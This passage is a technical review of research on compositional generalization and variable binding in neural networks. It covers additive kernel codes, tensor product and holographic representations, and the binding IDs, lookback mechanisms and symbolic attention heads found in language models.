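But the theorems show only that suitable directions exist, not that training finds them, and Garg and colleagues didn't measure a model. They also point out that the next layer has a limited number of units, each of which can act as only one probe. A layer that stores a million features can't pass them all on individually, so the next layer presumably does something other than read them one by one.

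### Separate parts are not enough

*When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) shows that even when a network has ideal features for the parts, a readout trained on them can fail on new combinations because of the task or the training data.

In some codes, the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. In the compositional code for coloured shapes, for example, a red circle is as similar to a red square as to a blue circle. If the code stays fixed while gradient descent trains a linear readout on it, the model is called a kernel model, because its output for a new input depends only on how similar that input is to each training input.

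The code may also pass through a wide network with random weights before it reaches the readout. This adds units that respond to particular pairs of parts, so the model can learn any training set, including one that requires it to pick out black circles and red triangles. For coloured shapes, its output has the form

f(colour, shape) = f₁(colour) + f₂(shape) + f₁₂(colour, shape)

where the last term is a value for the specific pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that this term disappears for a pair that was not in the training set. The model can only add a value for the colour to a value for the shape. With more than two parts, it can also use values for any smaller combinations that it met in training, and they call this *conjunction-wise additivity*.

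A model can't learn some simple relations this way, such as equivalence. Suppose it learns which items are equivalent and has to infer new cases, such as A = C from A = B and B = C. Let A and C belong to one group and D and F to another, and suppose the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC are all new. The outputs for AC and DF should be high and those for AF and DC low, but the model's outputs for the first two must add up to the same total as its outputs for the last two. This is the same problem as with the black circles and red triangles, but here pair units don't help. A model can, however, infer that A > C from A > B and B > C, because it can give each item a value and compare the values by subtraction.

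Training can also go wrong on a task that the model could solve in principle. Lippl and Stachenfeld's simplest case is addition. The inputs are pairs of numbers from −4 to 4, shown as symbols whose values the model has to learn. The model is trained only on pairs that include a zero, such as 3 + 0 and 0 + 3, and tested on all the others. A sum is additive by definition, so the model could get every test pair right.

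Suppose, however, that the code has some pair units. When the input is 3 + 0, let the unit for a 3 in first position have a squared activation of 0.4, and the unit for the pair (3, 0) a squared activation of 0.2. Gradient descent divides the answer between these two units in proportion to their squared activations, so the first contributes 2 and the pair unit contributes 1, which add up to the correct training answer of 3. The unit for a 0 in second position contributes nothing, because 3 + 0 and −3 + 0 push its weight in opposite directions.

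On the new sum 3 + 3, the two units for 3 contribute 2 each, and the unit for the pair (3, 3) contributes nothing because training never changed it. The model answers 4 instead of 6, and its answers to all other new sums are also a third too low. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak, since part of what the model learned about 3 has leaked into a unit that is useful only for one pair.

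Their general formula for the fraction of the correct answer that the model produces is

pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here S is one single-number unit's share of an input's total squared activation (0.4 in the example). p is how many numbers appear in training alongside every other number (1 in the example, because only zero does). The formula gives 2/3 for the example. Raising p to 4 gives 0.89, so broader training reduces the leak. Removing the pair units raises S to one half, and the leak disappears. By contrast, a very deep network with random weights represents only complete combinations, which turns the compositional code back into a local one.

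Biased training data can cause a more serious failure. In another task, the model must sort each input into category 1 or 2, using the input's first feature in context 1 and its second in context 2. Lippl and Stachenfeld leave out of the training data every input whose first feature indicates category 2 and whose second indicates category 1. In the data that remain, a model that ignores the features and always answers "category 1" in context 1 and "category 2" in context 2 is right two-thirds of the time. Some models learn this shortcut and memorise the exceptions. The shortcut is always wrong on the inputs left out, so these models score 0 per cent on them, while models that learn the proper rule score 100. The result depends on how strongly a model's code represents pairs of parts, which in turn depends on details such as the network's depth. Leaving out fewer inputs weakens the shortcut,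 and many more models then succeed.

Lippl and Stachenfeld found both failures in three kinds of vision network. Each input combined several images, one for each part: two numbers in the addition task, or a context and two features in the context task. The networks underestimated new sums, though the error shrank when training covered more numbers. They scored below chance on the hardest version of the context task. The theory doesn't accurately predict the size of these effects, probably because training changed the networks' codes. Such changes can even remove the problem. In one test, ordinary trained networks got new sums exactly right after training in which −4 and 4 appeared alongside every number, whereas a kernel model with pair units would have fallen short.

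The theory therefore applies best when the code is fixed, as it is for a linear probe on a frozen model. A language model trains its codes along with everything that uses them, so a result about fixed codes doesn't show that it can't learn equivalence. The failures caused by biased data seem more likely to occur in language models, since the vision networks had them too. Lippl and Stachenfeld leave tests on language models to future work.

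### What training has to supply

A network that learns its own code needs training data that push it towards a useful one. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug study this with artificial tasks built from modules. Each module is a table of weights, and adding several together gives a small network that turns input numbers into output numbers. The learner, a plain feed-forward network, receives the input and a description of the modules in use, and must predict the output. The number of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of modules in each combination.

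In some experiments, Redhardt and his co-authors withheld 99 per cent of the tasks or more. Performance on the withheld tasks improved as the family of tasks and the network grew, and the number of training tasks required grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. They suggest that larger networks learn the general solution instead of memorising tasks because the general solution is so much smaller. They prove that the number of units it requires grows only in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorising every task takes exponentially many, but they don't prove that gradient descent will find it.

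Scale was not enough without the right training coverage. Every module has to appear in training. The paper also shows that each group of modules must sometimes be combined with modules outside the group. In the coloured-shapes example, suppose that training pairs red and green only with circles and squares, and blue and black only with triangles and stars. A readout could add 5 to its weights for red and green and subtract 5 from its weights for circle and square without changing any training output, but its output for a green triangle would rise by 5. SCAN's "jump" leaves a similar gap because it appeared in training only as a one-word command.

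A few very common modules did no harm, but a few rare ones did, perhaps because a network can memorise the handful of tasks in which a rare module appears.

The experiments also show that a compositional code at the input isn't enough for a network to generalise to new tasks, and isn't necessary if the network can build one itself. When the description listed the modules directly, with one number for each, a linear rule could recover them from the input but not from the deeper layers of networks that failed on new tasks. When the description consisted only of worked examples, a linear rule couldn't recover the modules from the input but could recover them from the activations of networks that succeeded.

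The same relationship between recovery and success appeared, less strongly, in four image generators. Redhardt and colleagues gave them prompts such as a panda wearing a Hawaiian shirt, with melons for eyes. The generators did best on the kinds of prompt whose parts a linear rule could best recover from the activations. This is only a correlation, and an unusual prompt might make both generation and recovery harder.

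Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained vision networks to recognise two properties of an image, such as the shape and colour of an object, and tested them on pairings they had not seen. Adding new pairings to the training data improved the networks, as it had in Redhardt and colleagues' study. Adding four times as many images of the same pairings made little difference, and accuracy on unseen pairings remained 60 to 80 per cent lower than on familiar ones.

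When training covered less than about a tenth of the pairings, linear probes couldn't reliably recover the two properties from the networks' internal codes. With coverage between a quarter and three-quarters, probes recovered both properties perfectly, but the networks still got only 60 to 80 per cent of new pairings right. Above three-quarters, the vector for an image was close to a sum of one vector for each property, and accuracy on new pairings passed 90 per cent on most of the datasets. So a perfect probe score is weak evidence that a network can recombine the properties the probe finds. The probes in this experiment were trained on all the pairings, including those left out of the network's training, and such a probe can succeed even on a local code.

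If the vectors are sums, a linear classifier needs very little further data. Uselis and colleagues prove that it can learn to classify every pairing after training on each value in only two pairings, provided the vectors for the values are linearly independent (apart from one unavoidable overlap between the two properties). Their later theorem is roughly the reverse, deriving the sum from successful generalisation.

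Together, the two results make additive codes look very efficient but hard to learn, since the networks needed most of the pairings before they learned one. The large pretrained vision models CLIP and DINOv2 had only partly additive codes. With two pairings per value, the best model for each dataset recognised at least one property more than 90 per cent of the time, but no model was reliable on every property. CLIP was best with colours and DINOv2 with shapes.

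None of these experiments used a language model. Redhardt and colleagues tried one task description in words, but it only named the modules to combine. Researchers can seldom check the coverage of a language model's training text, and its size doesn't guarantee coverage. Uselis and colleagues found that most pairings of common nouns and adjectives, such as "melted apple", are missing from the captions of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images. Text corpora are far larger and more varied than captions, but they must have gaps of the same kind.

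The theory also simplifies the content of images. In their later paper, Uselis and colleagues describe each image by a list of concepts, and they acknowledge that the list doesn't record which attribute belongs to which object.

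## Binding items to positions in a vector

A sum of word vectors doesn't record the order of the words, just as a sum of features doesn't record which colour belongs to which animal. Suppose a model represents "cats" as (2, 1), "chase" as (1, 1) and "dogs" as (1, 3), and adds the three vectors to represent a sentence. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both become (4, 5), so no readout, however complex, can recover who is chasing whom.

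This is the binding problem, which also arises outside language. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4, and "if P, then Q" from "if Q, then P". A network that handles such cases has to record positions along with items.

### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky (1987) proposed a general solution, the tensor product representation. In this scheme, a sentence is a set of fillers (here, the words) that occupy roles (their positions), and each filler and role has a vector. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply each number in the filler's vector f by each number in the role's vector r. The products form a matrix, the tensor product f ⊗ r, with a row for each number in f and a column for each number in r. The code for the sentence is the sum of the matrices for all its filler-role pairs.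 In Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), each number in the matrix is the activity of one unit.

Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (1, 1), and let the nouns keep their vectors. (The verb is the same in both sentences, so we can leave it out.) For "cats" as subject, the products are 2 × 1, 2 × 0, 1 × 1 and 1 × 0, so the matrix has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 0). Here are the rows of all the matrices:

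| Sentence | Subject | Object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (2, 0), (1, 0) | (1, 1), (3, 3) | (3, 1), (4, 3) |
| Dogs chase cats | (1, 0), (3, 0) | (2, 2), (1, 1) | (3, 2), (4, 1) |

The sums differ, so the code distinguishes the two sentences. To find the filler in the subject role, we multiply the sum by an unbinding vector, which must have a dot product of 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. The vector (1, −1) meets both conditions. Multiplying the sum by it subtracts the second column from the first. For "cats chase dogs" this gives (3 − 1, 4 − 3) = (2, 1), the vector for "cats". For "dogs chase cats" it gives (3 − 2, 4 − 1) = (1, 3), the vector for "dogs". The unbinding vector for the object is (0, 1), which selects the second column. These two unbinding vectors have the same values as the probe vectors for "black" and "cat" in the black-cat example, and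 they likewise each recover one item from a sum.

McCoy and colleagues use a slightly more general formula to describe the vectors inside real networks:

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The sum is the matrix from the example. W is a fixed linear transformation that turns the matrix into a vector of the right length, and b is a constant offset. Without W, the number of units would have to equal the length of the filler vectors times the length of the role vectors. In a layer with 127 units, a prime number, either the fillers or the roles would then need to have length 1. W also allows for a network that uses the same code in rotated or stretched coordinates, which matters no more than measuring height in feet instead of metres.

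Unbinding from the matrix is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. At most two role vectors can be independent if each has only two numbers. Suppose the three positions in a list have the role vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2). The third is twice the second minus the first, so any vector whose dot product with each of the first two is 0 also has a dot product of 0 with the third, which makes exact unbinding impossible. If the fillers are single numbers, the lists 1, 3, 1 and 2, 1, 2 both get the code (5, 5).

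The failure is milder when a large space holds many roles whose vectors are nearly at right angles. Unbinding then returns the right filler plus small amounts of the others. This is the same interference that occurs between features in superposition, and a later step can often remove it by choosing the nearest known filler. Smolensky described the code as saturating gracefully as structures grow.

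W can also make unbinding harder. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted the formula to small networks with 256 units, using matrices of 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. No linear map can compress 4,096 arbitrary numbers into 256 units without loss, yet an approximate inverse of W often recovered the matrix well enough for unbinding. Zhang and McCoy have no principled explanation, but suggest that the matrices may occupy only part of the 4,096-dimensional space. That must be true in this case, because their sequences had 20 possible items in six positions, so apart from a few constant markers, only 120 different products can occur, which 256 units have room for.

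### One rule for all the pairs

For any one role, the filler's contribution to E is a linear function of the filler's vector. We can therefore give each role its own linear map and write the code for "cats chase dogs" as

E = A_subject f_cats + A_object f_dogs + b

These maps come from W. In the example, W has a block of weights W₁ for the first column of the matrix and a block W₂ for the second. The subject role is (1, 0), so A_subject is W₁. The object role is (1, 1), so A_object is W₁ + W₂.

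If we count "cats as subject" and "dogs as object" as features, the code is still a sum of features, as the linear representation hypothesis requires. The tensor product adds a rule for their directions. Applying A_object to any noun's vector gives the direction for that noun as object.

The alternative is to give every pair, such as "blackdog" or "whitecat", its own unrelated direction. McCoy and colleagues think this unlikely in a language model because it would take so many directions. Some of their test sentences, such as "The spy helped the poet", draw on 80 nouns that can be subject or object. A separate vector for each noun in each role would require 160 vectors, while the rule needs 82 (80 for fillers and 2 for roles). With ten roles, the totals would be 800 and 90.

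This comparison makes the rule look more compact than it is, because it leaves out W. W has a column for each number in the matrix, and each column is as long as the network's activation vector. If the filler vectors have 80 numbers and the role vectors have 2, W has 160 columns, as many as the independent features it was meant to replace. It can also reproduce those features exactly. If each noun's vector has a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere, and the role vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each pair selects its own column of W, and the columns can be anything. The rule saves space and constrains the directions only when the vectors are shorter. With ten numbers per filler, W has 20 columns for the same 160 pairs.

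### When the rule determines an unseen pair

In the hedgehog test from COGS, the unseen pair is "hedgehog as object." Suppose a network's code follows the tensor product formula, and we know the filler and role vectors and what W does to the products for the familiar pairs, but not W itself. Can we then work out the vector for "hedgehog as object"?

The rule determines the vector of an unseen pair only if the pair's product lies in the span of the familiar products, meaning the set of all their weighted sums. W is linear, so its output for a product in the span must be the same weighted sum of the familiar outputs. If the product lies outside the span, we could change W so that every familiar output stayed the same and the new output became anything we liked.

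If the fillers are linearly independent and so are the roles, all their products are linearly independent too. No unseen product lies in the span of the others, so nothing about "hedgehog as object" can be inferred from "hedgehog as subject" and "cats as object". The rule can extend to new pairs only if the fillers or the roles are linearly dependent.

Suppose that "wolves" has the vector (3, 4), the sum of the vectors for "cats" and "dogs". All three nouns are familiar as subjects, but only "cats" and "dogs" are familiar as objects. The matrix for "wolves" as object has the rows (3, 3) and (4, 4), which is the sum of the matrices for "cats" and "dogs" as objects. The vector for "wolves as object" must therefore be the sum of the vectors for "cats as object" and "dogs as object". This relationship would not help if "dogs" were also new as an object. When the roles are independent, the new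 filler must be a weighted sum of fillers already familiar in the same role. With 80 nouns and ten numbers per filler, ten suitable nouns in the object role are enough to determine the other 70.

Role vectors can also be linearly dependent. If the first three positions in a list are represented by (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2), a word's contribution in third place is twice its contribution in second place minus its contribution in first place. If a word is familiar in any two of these positions, its contribution in the remaining one is therefore fixed, even if the word's own vector is unrelated to every other word's.

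But exact unbinding failed for these roles. If the roles are independent, generalisation has to come from dependent fillers, and then no linear probe can cleanly separate "wolves" from "cats" and "dogs", as with the three features stored in two units. The network could unbind the subject exactly but would still need a non-linear step to identify the noun. Dependent roles with independent fillers would also work for some purposes. The network could recover which role "cats" occupies, rather than which noun is the subject, as long as no word appeared twice. Exact unbinding and generalisation are therefore compatible, but the roles and fillers can't all be independent.

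McCoy and colleagues tested two artificial encoders for sequences of letters. One used a tensor product, and the other had an unrelated vector for each pair of letter and position. The researchers left both encoders' random weights untrained so that no extra structure could develop. Decoders trained to copy the sequences from these codes were more than 99 per cent accurate with either encoder. The researchers then fitted the tensor product formula to each encoder, leaving out certain pairs, such as A in first position. The formula worked well for both encoders on the pairs used in the fit. On the pairs left out, it worked for the tensor product encoder but failed completely for the other. A good fit to the included pairs is therefore no evidence of a shared rule, and tests on trained models have to include pairs left out of the fit.

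Even a formula that fits every vector may not describe how the network produces them. McCoy and colleagues give the example of word2vec, an early method that learned a separate vector for each word. Its vectors reportedly had the pattern king − man + woman ≈ queen. But word2vec is only a lookup table, so if its training text had lacked the word "queen", training would not have moved that word's vector into the right place. A language model's vectors might likewise fit a formula for every pair in its training data but not for a new pair such as "hedgehog as object".

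### Nested structures and holographic codes

In "Bob knows that cats chase dogs", the clause "cats chase dogs" is itself a filler. Its code is a matrix, and multiplying a matrix by a role vector gives a three-dimensional array. If the filler vector for a word has 100 numbers and each role vector has 10, a simple clause takes 1,000 numbers, a clause inside a clause takes 10,000, and one more level of nesting takes 100,000.

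*Holographic Reduced Representations* (Plate, 1995) kept the size fixed by binding vectors with circular convolution. For two vectors of the same length, this means forming the usual matrix and adding the numbers along each diagonal, wrapping round at the edges. The matrix for "cats chase dogs" has the rows (3, 1) and (4, 3), so its diagonals sum to 3 + 3 and 1 + 4, giving (6, 5). For "dogs chase cats" the result is (4, 6). The codes still differ, but each is only as long as the vector for a single noun, so it can serve as a filler in a larger structure. Plate's *Estimating Analogical Similarity by Dot-Products of Holographic Reduced Representations* also used the fixed size to compare whole nested structures with a single dot product.

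Unbinding generally returns only a noisy approximation of the filler, because two sums don't contain enough information to recover four arbitrary numbers. Longer vectors reduce the noise, and adding more pairs increases it. In a 1991 paper, Plate proposed cleaning up the result with a separate associative memory, which can replace a noisy vector with the stored vector it most resembles. That works for a stored word such as "cats", but a clause that is new to the network won't be in the memory. The network would have to unbind the noisy clause further, down to its words, before it could clean anything up, so noise affects new combinations most.

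Plate's method is a special case of the formula in which W sums the diagonals. McCoy and colleagues note that all the major codes in this tradition are also special cases, so fitting the formula to a network can't show which code the network uses.

### Other schemes a network might use

In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) survey ways networks might bind features and ask which would suit a transformer. One candidate represents the ordered pair (x, y) as Ax + By, where A and B are fixed matrices. These matrices are the role-specific maps described above, used without explicit role vectors. If A and B are random rotation matrices, a feature's direction in first position will be nearly orthogonal to its direction in second position, and a probe can read either. But the layer then has to store twice as many features, which increases interference.

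Attention does something similar when it transforms information from other positions and adds it to a token's vector. Each transformation could act as a slot for later layers to read, although the slots would overlap and have no units of their own. The comparison is inexact because attention's matrices usually preserve only part of a vector, their outputs need not be at right angles to each other, and the transformer also has non-linear steps.

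Two matrices are enough to encode a tree of any depth. Each branching point gets the vector M₁c₁ + M₂c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the vectors of its left and right branches. An item on the left of a right branch is multiplied by M₂M₁, and an item on the right of a left branch by M₁M₂. These products generally differ, so the two positions stay distinct. The vector has the same number of dimensions at any depth, but deeper trees cause more interference.

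Another code uses vectors of zeros and ones. It shuffles the entries of y in a fixed way, compares the result with x entry by entry, and records a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match. Anyone who knows y and the shuffle can then recover x exactly. However, storing a lot of information this way requires extremely long vectors.

Binding can also involve more than one token's vector. In BERT, an older transformer, researchers found a linear map that makes the squared distance between two words' vectors roughly match the number of steps between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree. A token's vector could also contain a pointer to another token's position, or two tokens could carry matching identifiers that mark them as linked. These identifiers would only need to match and needn't mean anything, so a search for directions with recognisable meanings could miss them.

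Binding may also produce misleading features. If a layer's vectors have the form x + Ay, a sparse autoencoder is likely to find two directions for each feature, v and Av. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. They imagine a layer that adds information about the previous token to each token's vector. A probe trained on the vector of a harmless final word might learn the echo direction for toxicity, which reflects the previous word, and predict toxic text accurately. But subtracting that direction might do little to prevent toxic text if the next word depends more on the current token's toxicity.

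Multiplicative binding could be worse for sparse autoencoders, because if any of m features can bind to any other, there are up to m² pair directions, and many pairs will be too rare for an autoencoder to find. For example, "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough to find while "inspiring architecture" is not. Wattenberg and Viégas see a possible sign of this in one language model, where researchers found separate features for prepositions in scientific text and in discussions of poetry, but no general feature for English prepositions.

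They describe these arguments as conjectural, and narrow features could have other causes. But echo features should be testable. If a single linear map carried many features onto their duplicates, that would be strong evidence that the network uses a shared rule.

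## Tracking which attribute belongs to which entity

In the prompt "Alice lives in Paris, Bob lives in Rome. Where does Bob live?", Alice and Bob are what researchers call entities, and the cities are their attributes. A model can't have learned in training where this Bob lives, so it has to record both pairings as it processes the prompt, then find the right one when it reaches the question. A tensor product has to fit all the pairings into one code, but a transformer keeps a separate activation vector for each token, so it can spread them over several vectors.

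### Binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model gives each entity and its attribute matching tags, which they call binding IDs. For entity e and attribute a in pair number k, the vectors at the two tokens would be

entity vector = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

attribute vector = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f_E(e) and f_A(a) represent the words, and b_E(k) and b_A(k) are the tags. "Bob" and "Rome" both carry a tag for the second pair, so the model can answer the question by finding the city whose tag matches Bob's. Adding a tag is enough because each word has its own vector. If the model added all four vectors together, the total would be the same regardless of who lived where.

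Feng and Steinhardt ran most of their experiments on LLaMA-30B. (The prompts named countries, as in "Alice lives in the capital city of France", so the model also had to supply the capital.) In the first experiment, they replaced the vectors at one token with vectors from another prompt. Suppose the other prompt puts Carol in Madrid and Dave in Berlin. "Berlin" and "Rome" are each in the second pair of their prompt, so they should carry the same tag. If the vectors at "Berlin" replace those at "Rome", the model should output that Bob lives in Berlin, and LLaMA-30B behaved as predicted.

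Another experiment swapped the position information that attention used for "Alice" and "Bob". This hardly changed the answers, and doing the same to the attributes had only a small effect. The model therefore wasn't finding the answer by the token's location in the prompt.

In the most direct test, Feng and Steinhardt changed only the tags. They averaged the vectors for the first and second attributes over 500 samples, then subtracted the first average from the second. Averaging cancels out the particular words, leaving the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference to the vector for "Paris" and subtracting it from the vector for "Rome" should make the model answer as if Alice lived in Rome and Bob in Paris. Accuracy on the original pairings fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. Swapping the entities' tags instead had the same effect. Swapping both sets of tags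 restored accuracy to at least 97 per cent, because the tags matched again. Using random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The tags also work across tasks. In prompts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tag differences with differences estimated from other tasks. The model scored 88 per cent with tags from the original task, 80 per cent with tags from prompts about favourite foods and 71 per cent with tags from prompts about coloured shapes, where chance was 33 per cent. Tags from short biographies gave only 47 per cent, but each biography takes up many tokens, which makes its tag hard to estimate this way.

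This is good evidence that the model can bind words that never appeared together in its training data. It only needs a vector for Rome and a tag for the second pair, both of which it also uses in other prompts. The experiments paired names and countries arbitrarily, so memorised pairings can't explain the results.

But models don't always use tags. Tulu, a 13-billion-parameter model, was given a multiple-choice task in which it had to track which letter stood for "positive" and which for "negative". It stored each letter together with its meaning, in the vectors at the last two tokens of each option.

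### Looking back for the answer

Swapping tags changes the answer but doesn't show how the model gets from a tag to a word. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces this process, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The model reads a story in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then answers a question about what one of them believes a container holds.

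They call the process a lookback. In the Alice and Bob prompt, the model would first mark "Bob" as the second person. Attention copies this mark to "Rome", where it acts as an address for the information stored there. Attention also copies the mark to the "Bob" in the question and from there to the end of the prompt, where it acts as a pointer. Attention compares a query vector from the current token with key vectors from earlier tokens. The pointer supplies the query and the address supplies the key, so a match lets the model copy the stored information to the end of the prompt.

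In the drinks stories, Prakash and colleagues found two lookbacks in a row. The first retrieves a mark showing whether the drink came first or second, and the second uses this mark to retrieve the drink's name. They separated the two steps by copying the final token's vector from one story into another. The correct answer in the story they copied from was tea, which came first. The story they copied into had beer first and coffee second, and its correct answer was coffee.

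The model should output "tea" if the copied vector already contained the answer, and "beer" if it contained only a pointer to the first drink. Copying the vector at layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and copying it after layer 56 produced "tea". The "beer" result is strong evidence for a pointer, because "beer" is the wrong answer to both stories and copying an answer forward would not produce it. The test used 80 pairs of stories, all of which the model had originally answered correctly.

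*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes reliance on such order marks as a common finding. These marks are compatible with the experiment in which "Alice" and "Bob" changed places, because that experiment moved the vectors after the model had already marked them. Order can determine which mark a word receives even if the model doesn't use the word's location later.

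In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) studied prompts in which an entity's attribute changes, such as when Bob moves to Oslo. In Gemma and Llama models, a small group of attention heads passes on the new binding and uses it when the question names the entity. The binding signal appears in both queries and keys in Gemma, but mainly in keys in Llama.

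*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) tested whether an entity's token keeps a lasting record of its attributes. Two entities each had one colour in reality and another in a painting. Probes at one entity's token recovered its own colours only slightly better than the other entity's, and this advantage disappeared within about 16 filler sentences. The proposed explanation is that the model retrieves the colour from the original text when required. If so, a probe on the wrong token could miss a binding that the model can use.

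### Heads that carry variables

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied a more abstract task, in which words fill the variables of a rule. Each prompt gives two examples of one pattern, either ABA or ABB, then the first two words of a third example. For instance, after "lamp river lamp" and "seven cloud seven", "paper green" should be followed by "paper". Llama3-70B solved 95 per cent of these problems, although the words were random.

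Yang and colleagues identified three kinds of attention head. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the last word of each example with the words before it and record whether it fills A or B. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use these records to predict which variable comes next. In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that fills this variable in the unfinished example, much as the second lookback finds the drink.

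To test whether the early heads represent a variable or just a word, they compared examples such as "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", which fills A in the first and B in the second. When they copied a symbol abstraction head's output at the final "lamp" from one prompt to the other, the model shifted towards the answer required by the other rule. When they disabled the most important heads of each kind, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling less important heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only when almost all the heads in the model were disabled.

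The variables aren't perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head depend mostly on the variable but retain some information about the word. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why a model's reasoning sometimes depends on the subject matter. They also propose that the early heads pass on the relative position of the matching word, in which case "A" would mean little more than "same as the first word". Such a variable is still useful because it works with any word, but it is much less than a general system for manipulating symbols.

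In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers on the same kind of task to find out when such variables develop. They added the average difference between the two rules to the vector at the example's last word, then measured how often the model switched to the other rule's answer. This rate was near zero after training on 200 examples and 100 per cent after training on 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 words, it was 5 per cent when training covered two rules and 95 per cent when training covered ten.

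In another experiment, some words always filled the same variable during training. When every word did, the models still scored close to 100 per cent on similar test prompts, but the flip rate fell from 98 per cent to near zero. Models with small vocabularies failed when the test reversed the words' roles, apparently because they had learned which words go with A and which with B.

Li and Webb found a similar effect when they trained models to match entities with attributes. The flip rate for binding tags fell from 100 to 44 per cent when each token appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute. Ordinary text has a similar bias, since "Bob" is seldom something a person has and "Rome" is seldom a person. LLaMA-30B developed usable tags anyway, so the result from small models trained on one task doesn't transfer directly to language models.

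Networks without attention also reached a flip rate of 100 per cent on both tasks. Li and Webb conclude that varied data matters more than architecture, which seems right for these tasks. But the result also means that the flip test can't identify the three-head mechanism. The transformers they trained had symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two kinds, and applied the rule by gradually rotating the final token's vector instead. A high flip rate shows that a network represents the rule separately from the words, but many mechanisms could produce that separation.

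### More facts and more pairs

Almost all these binding experiments used two or three pairs, with one fact about each entity. If Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, tagging both cities as Jose's doesn't show which is his birthplace and which is his home. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) found that Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B arrange such facts in a rough grid. One direction in activation space corresponds to the order of the entities, and another to the order of the relations, such as birthplace and home. "Berlin" is in the cell where Jose's row meets the column for homes.

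When Dai and colleagues moved the vector for "Berlin" around this grid, the model favoured Berlin most strongly when the vector was in the correct cell. Disturbing vectors along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect. A grid may help a model represent new combinations, because the model can specify a cell by combining a familiar row with a familiar column.

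However, the columns depend partly on meaning, since similar relations lie close together. The grid's location also changes with the subject matter. Dai and colleagues aligned the grids for different subjects by shifting the vectors, but their formula allows a separate shift for each cell. Such shifts could align the average positions in almost any two grids, so the alignment is weak evidence that the grids share a structure.

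Adding entities causes a different problem. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested prompts with up to 20 groups of entities and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer. Their method can be adapted to the Alice and Bob prompt. In the original prompt, Alice lives in Paris, Bob in Rome, Carol in Oslo and Dave in Lima, and the question is where Dave lives. In the second prompt, Bob lives in Paris, Alice in Oslo, Carol in Rome and Dave in Lima, and the question is where Alice lives. The experimenters copy the final token's vector from the second prompt into the original, just before the model retrieves the answer. The new answer depends on what the vector points to:

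| Route | What the vector points to | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Rome |
| Lexical | The pair containing Alice | Paris |
| Reflexive | The word "Oslo" | Oslo |

The reflexive route is useful for questions such as "Who lives in Rome?" The model can only attend to earlier tokens, so the token "Bob" can't contain information about "Rome", which comes later. The model instead stores a pointer to "Bob" at the "Rome" token and retrieves it when "Rome" appears in the question. To check that this was a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the vector from a second prompt whose answer did not appear in the original. The model did not give that answer when they copied the vector before retrieval, but did when they copied it one layer later.

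They tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. With 20 groups, the positional route controlled the answer when it pointed to the first or last group, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it pointed to one in the middle. There, the other two routes often determined the answer instead, and many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the one the positional route pointed to. The positional route became less reliable in the middle as the number of groups rose from 3 to 20. This may be why tags look decisive in a two-person prompt, where each person is either first or last.

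Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula for the score that a model gives the candidate answer in group i:

score(i) = positional bump at i + lexical spike at i + reflexive spike at i

The bump is centred on the group that the positional route points to and spreads to its neighbours, especially in the middle of the list. Each spike affects only one group. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 against the probabilities from a small Gemma model. The positional route alone, with a bump, scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the question asked for. A positional route that always chose exactly one group scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely. The other routes clearly matter, but much of the improvement from 0.44 to 0.95 comes from allowing position to be imprecise.

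Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the routes disagree in these experiments, so the results don't measure how often a model answers an ordinary question wrongly. When they made the positional route agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer those two routes supported. Long prompts may be harder, because the lexical route weakened and the positional route became less precise as the researchers put more filler text between the groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional route carried almost no information about groups in the first half of the list, except the first. The researchers suggest this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

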